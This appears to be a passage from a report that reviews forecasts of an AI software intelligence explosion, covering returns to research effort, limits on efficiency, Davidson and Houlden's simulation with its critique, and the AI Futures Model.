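Suppose an AI company reports that efficiency grew 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Ord points out that this pattern could continue forever without a singularity. Efficiency would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and its growth rate would be finite at every date.

Whether there is a singularity depends on what happens at every level of efficiency up to infinity, but measurements cover only a limited range. Even if r is above 1 today, it could fall later, or the rounds could stop getting shorter. If r is below 1, returns could still rise after a discovery that opens up a new approach. A forecaster who predicts a singularity or rules one out from the data alone has to assume that the same equation holds far beyond the measured range. Ord still counts measured returns as limited evidence, and they can help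 forecast the next hundredfold gain even if they can't show whether growth would continue forever.

Physical limits could rule out a singularity without such an extrapolation, because they apply no matter how well the research goes. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes work by Jafari and colleagues that links the growth of AI capability to the resources it requires. They derive conditions under which physical and information-theoretic limits rule out a singularity.

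How long growth accelerates before reaching those limits depends partly on how short the rounds can become, which AI companies can measure. Ord suggests requiring them to report their generation times (how long each round takes), especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If reported efficiency grew faster while these times stayed the same, the acceleration would have to come from larger gains per round, and Ord's theorem would rule out a singularity for as long as that continued.

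## How fast and how far could efficiency rise before reaching its limits?

A fixed stock of chips can hold only finitely many different programs, so one of them must be the most efficient, and progress can go no further than that program. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1 for this reason, but they are uncertain how much progress is possible first. Progress might become slightly faster or a hundred times faster before r falls that low.

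### Tenfold faster progress in 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculate how soon AI progress could become ten times as fast as today. They use the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, efficiency has to double about 8.5 times, which they round up to nine. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent estimates for training efficiency, and add up the series:

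4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The λ of 1.40 is above the usual upper bound of 1, so the table uses a lower λ with the same ratio of λ to β (r = 1.39). Only the first row, excluding its last column, comes from Chan and colleagues.

| λ | β | Each doubling takes | Progress is ten times as fast after | Efficiency gain by then |
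|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% as long as the last | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 months | 3,900-fold |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 87% | 32 months | 130,000-fold |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 93% | 54 months | 900 million-fold |

Setting λ to 1 adds only six months. The last column changes much more, because a tenfold rise in the growth rate requires efficiency to grow by a factor of 10^(1/(λ−β)). With λ at 0.4, the software would need to become almost a billion times as efficient before progress was ten times as fast, and that much improvement may not be possible.

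The 4.5 months and the value of r also come from different data. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models uses efficiency that triples each year, or doubles every 7.6 months. If the first doubling takes that long, the 17 months become 29. Alternatively, r might need to be higher to match the 4.5-month doubling.

In another respect, the calculation is conservative. It starts from today's pace of progress, which assumes that the AIs taking over research at first only match the people they replace. Chan and colleagues think one company could run millions of AI researchers, so progress might jump as soon as AIs take over.

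### Adding a jump at the start and a limit at the end

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, models a jump in research labour and a limit on efficiency. The simulation begins when AI can do all AI research, defined as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. Research labour therefore rises 900-fold. The simulation assumes that compute stays fixed from then on and that development doesn't pause for safety checks.

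Research effort depends on labour and on compute for experiments, with an elasticity of substitution of σ = 1 between them. If γ is again the weight of compute, each doubling of software takes 2^(β − λ(1−γ)) times as long as the last, and the returns to research effort are r = λ(1−γ)/β. Unlike before, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit.

Under this rule, progress accelerates until r falls to 1. If r starts at r₀, that happens after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance to the limit, counted in doublings. In the median case, r₀ is 1.2 and the limit is 11 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) away, so acceleration ends a sixth of the way there, after training efficiency has risen about 70-fold. If r₀ were 2.4, acceleration would continue until efficiency had risen 2.6 million-fold. Once r falls below 1, efficiency keeps growing, but its growth rate falls.

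Nobody has evidence that returns decline so regularly, and Davidson and Houlden say the assumption could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse while efficiency is still far from its limit if further gains need enormous experiments, or they might hold up until efficiency is within a factor of ten of the limit.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the initial jump in three ways. First, five AI researchers guessed that such a workforce would make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to growing compute, so they convert this mean into a tenfold jump for software. Second, the same researchers estimated separate benefits, such as fewer bugs and more small experiments, and the total came to 28-fold. Third, the economic model gives 15-fold, with λ at 0.6 and γ at one half. In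 the model, having 30 times as many researchers contributes 30^0.3, or 2.8, while having them think 30 times as fast contributes 30^0.5, or 5.5, because faster thinking adds no duplicated work.

Davidson and Houlden choose a lower range, from 2-fold to 32-fold with a median of 8-fold, because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements. A sceptic who accepts that scarce experiments cap the gain in research speed at sixfold would reject even the median.

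Davidson and Houlden get their starting value for r by adjusting the computer vision estimate of 1.4 for the same factors that Eth and Davidson considered. Allowing for gains in ability raises it to 2.8, and allowing for post-training raises it to about 4. Holding compute for experiments fixed lowers it to 3, and holding the scale of hardware fixed lowers it to 1.7. For that last step, they use an OpenAI estimate of progress in image recognition at a fixed level of ability, where efficiency doubled every 16 months instead of every nine. Finally, they subtract 0.5 for progress before full automation, which leaves 1.2. They use a range from a third of this to three times as much, or 0.4 to 3.6.

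About 60% of that range, on a logarithmic scale, lies above 1. But the last adjustment alone is larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold, so whether the median run accelerates depends on judgement calls.

### How far away the limit might be

The estimate of the limit starts from the human brain, which uses very roughly 10^24 operations to learn up to adulthood. If the first AI able to automate research takes 10^28 operations to train and, once trained, gets as much out of each operation as a human expert, its training is four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Davidson and Houlden widen this estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude.

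Then they ask how much more efficiently than a brain a system could learn. The largest potential gain comes from the amount of training data. The Chinchilla scaling rule suggests about 20 pieces of data for each parameter in a model. A brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. If the rule applied to brains, a system with the same ability could be trained with 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation. They put the gain anywhere from tenfold to 100,000-fold because brains may follow a different rule.

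The other items are smaller and mostly guesses:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Assumed gain |
|---|---|
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10-fold |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300-fold |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100-fold |
| Going beyond the best human brains | 3 to 10-fold |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30-fold |
| Better coordination between AIs | 3 to 10-fold |

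Multiplying all the low figures, including the one for data, gives 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying all the high ones gives 14. Davidson and Houlden find 14 extremely high and suspect some double counting, so they reduce it to 10. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives their final range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They note that Epoch AI has documented a gain of only about two orders of magnitude over three years in the efficiency of training a language model to a fixed level of performance, and has not documented a much larger gain over any period.

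Other published estimates are not independent of this one. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates about 12 orders of magnitude for software, but it takes the gains beyond the brain from Davidson and Houlden. Its total is slightly higher because it assumes that GPT-6, which didn't exist yet, would take 10^29 operations to train. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same two training figures to estimate that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people. It guesses that training efficiency could grow a billion-fold in a decade if the software feedback loop works, and a thousandfold if it doesn't.

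Physics sets firmer limits on hardware efficiency. Forethought estimates that chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient within the current technology, and a few million times as efficient before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. No known law sets a comparable minimum for the computation a given piece of research requires.

Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude also doesn't quite fit the efficiency model. It describes how much more capable a system could become with the same training compute, whereas in an efficiency explosion the AIs stay equally capable and need less compute to run. There may be much less room for that kind of gain. No software could make a pocket calculator do the work of a top researcher. Davidson and Houlden also estimate that a fourfold gain in training efficiency reduces the compute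 needed to run a model by a factor of only two to four. If that held all the way to the limit, the number of AI researchers running on the same chips might grow by only half as many orders of magnitude as training efficiency.

A shortage of training data could stop progress earlier. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even today's pace after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for AIs that outperform them. In mathematics and coding, developers already train models on the models' own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. This method should suit AI research fairly well, since AIs can quickly test many software changes. In biology, they might have to rely on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world.

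### How many years of progress fit into one

Davidson and Houlden draw the inputs at random from their ranges and run the simulation many times. They express the results in years of recent AI progress, which includes the contribution from growing compute. Effective compute for training has grown about tenfold a year, so they count each tenfold increase as one year.

| Progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
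|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

They round the figures for one year to 60% and 20%. Six years' worth of progress would be a million-fold gain in effective compute. By one estimate they cite, that could turn 30,000 AI researchers who match top experts into 30 million much more capable ones, each thinking four times as fast.

Most of the 57% comes from the initial jump. Software accounts for half of recent progress, so fitting three years of progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as today. If the pace stayed constant after the jump, a jump of sixfold or more would be enough, which has a 60% probability under the range of 2 to 32. With all inputs at their medians, the declining-returns rule makes progress peak at only a quarter to a third above its first-day speed, and about four years' worth fits into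 the first year. (These figures are calculated from Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, with the limit 70 to 90 software doublings away.) The forecast of three years in one is therefore weak evidence on whether r exceeds 1.

Making ten years of progress in one year is a stronger test of the feedback loop, because the limit has to be more than ten orders of magnitude away and returns have to stay high until software is close to it. Davidson and Houlden consider this plausible but unlikely. They also say that progress won't be 30 times as fast over a whole year without a major change in how AI works. This follows almost directly from their assumed limit, which allows at most 16 years of progress in any run.

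Adding time to retrain the AIs barely changed the results. Starting before full automation, with AI help increasing over five years, raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%. This version uses a higher r and a more distant limit because it doesn't need to deduct the progress made before full automation.

### Do the probabilities claim too much?

After Davidson and Houlden published the simulation, a critic objected that its equations and probabilities made the forecast look much better supported than it was, and worried that this would mislead readers who saw only the headline figures. The critic asked why fundamentally better learning algorithms should bring a 3- to 30-fold gain rather than a 300-fold or 3 million-fold one. The known laws of physics hardly narrow the range, and much of the evidence for the initial jump consists of guesses by a handful of researchers.

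Davidson replied that the simulation is only four lines of code, and that most of the paper is devoted to estimating each input in several ways. Writing the assumptions down lets other people change them and see how the results change, which they can't do with an unexplained guess. The paper rounds its main results and warns readers not to trust the exact numbers. But Davidson agreed that the estimate for learning algorithms was especially poorly grounded, and that the true uncertainty about the limit was much wider than the range in the simulation.

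He then reran the simulation with the maximum gain beyond human learning raised from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years in one rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of 15 years in four months rose from about zero to about 10%. The critic's objection therefore matters most for the forecasts of extreme acceleration, which a wider range makes more likely.

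The three-year forecast is less sensitive to the limit, but it depends on the initial jump, for which there is also little evidence. If a shortage of compute for experiments kept the jump below sixfold, most runs that reached three years would need real acceleration to do so.

### A model based on research taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates the path from today's systems to an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, then to one that can replace all its researchers, and finally to superintelligence. It gives the most weight to "research taste", or skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it can speed up research even if the number of experiments never grows.

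The developers ask whether improving research taste alone could sustain an acceleration, with no extra compute or further improvement in coding. The answer depends on how much more the best researchers get out of an experiment than average researchers do, how quickly AIs' taste improves, and how quickly ideas become harder to find. At the median settings it could not, since each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, while r starts above 1 in roughly 60% of Davidson and Houlden's range.

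The two percentages describe slightly different feedback loops, but much of the disagreement comes from how each team estimates the value of more capable AI. Davidson and Houlden convert gains in ability into an equivalent number of extra researchers, which doubles their estimate of r. The AI Futures Project considers extra researchers an unnatural unit for these gains. It bases its estimate of how fast AIs' research taste will improve on how quickly they have gone from matching weaker humans to matching the best on other measures. This evidence is also indirect, since an AI might overtake people at a well-defined task much faster than at judging research. In the group's previous model, published with its AI 2027 scenario, each doubling took about 70% as long as the last. Most of the change since then comes from the new estimate of how quickly taste improves.

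The AI Futures Model also lets compute grow. Progress can therefore continue in runs where taste alone would not sustain it, and very fast and very slow outcomes are both less common than in the group's previous model. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the developers, the model gives a 26% chance of going from full automation of coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. His own forecasts are 30% and 60%. He raises the three-year figure more mainly because the model omits AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which would take longer to matter.

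A more detailed model still depends on uncertain inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, compared with eight in its own. It reports that one of the 33, which describes whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. That parameter mainly affects when an explosion might begin. Daniel Kokotajlo, another developer of the AI Futures Model, thinks that disagreements about how to model an explosion's speed currently matter more than evidence about any parameter's value. He expected little evidence to arrive in 2026.
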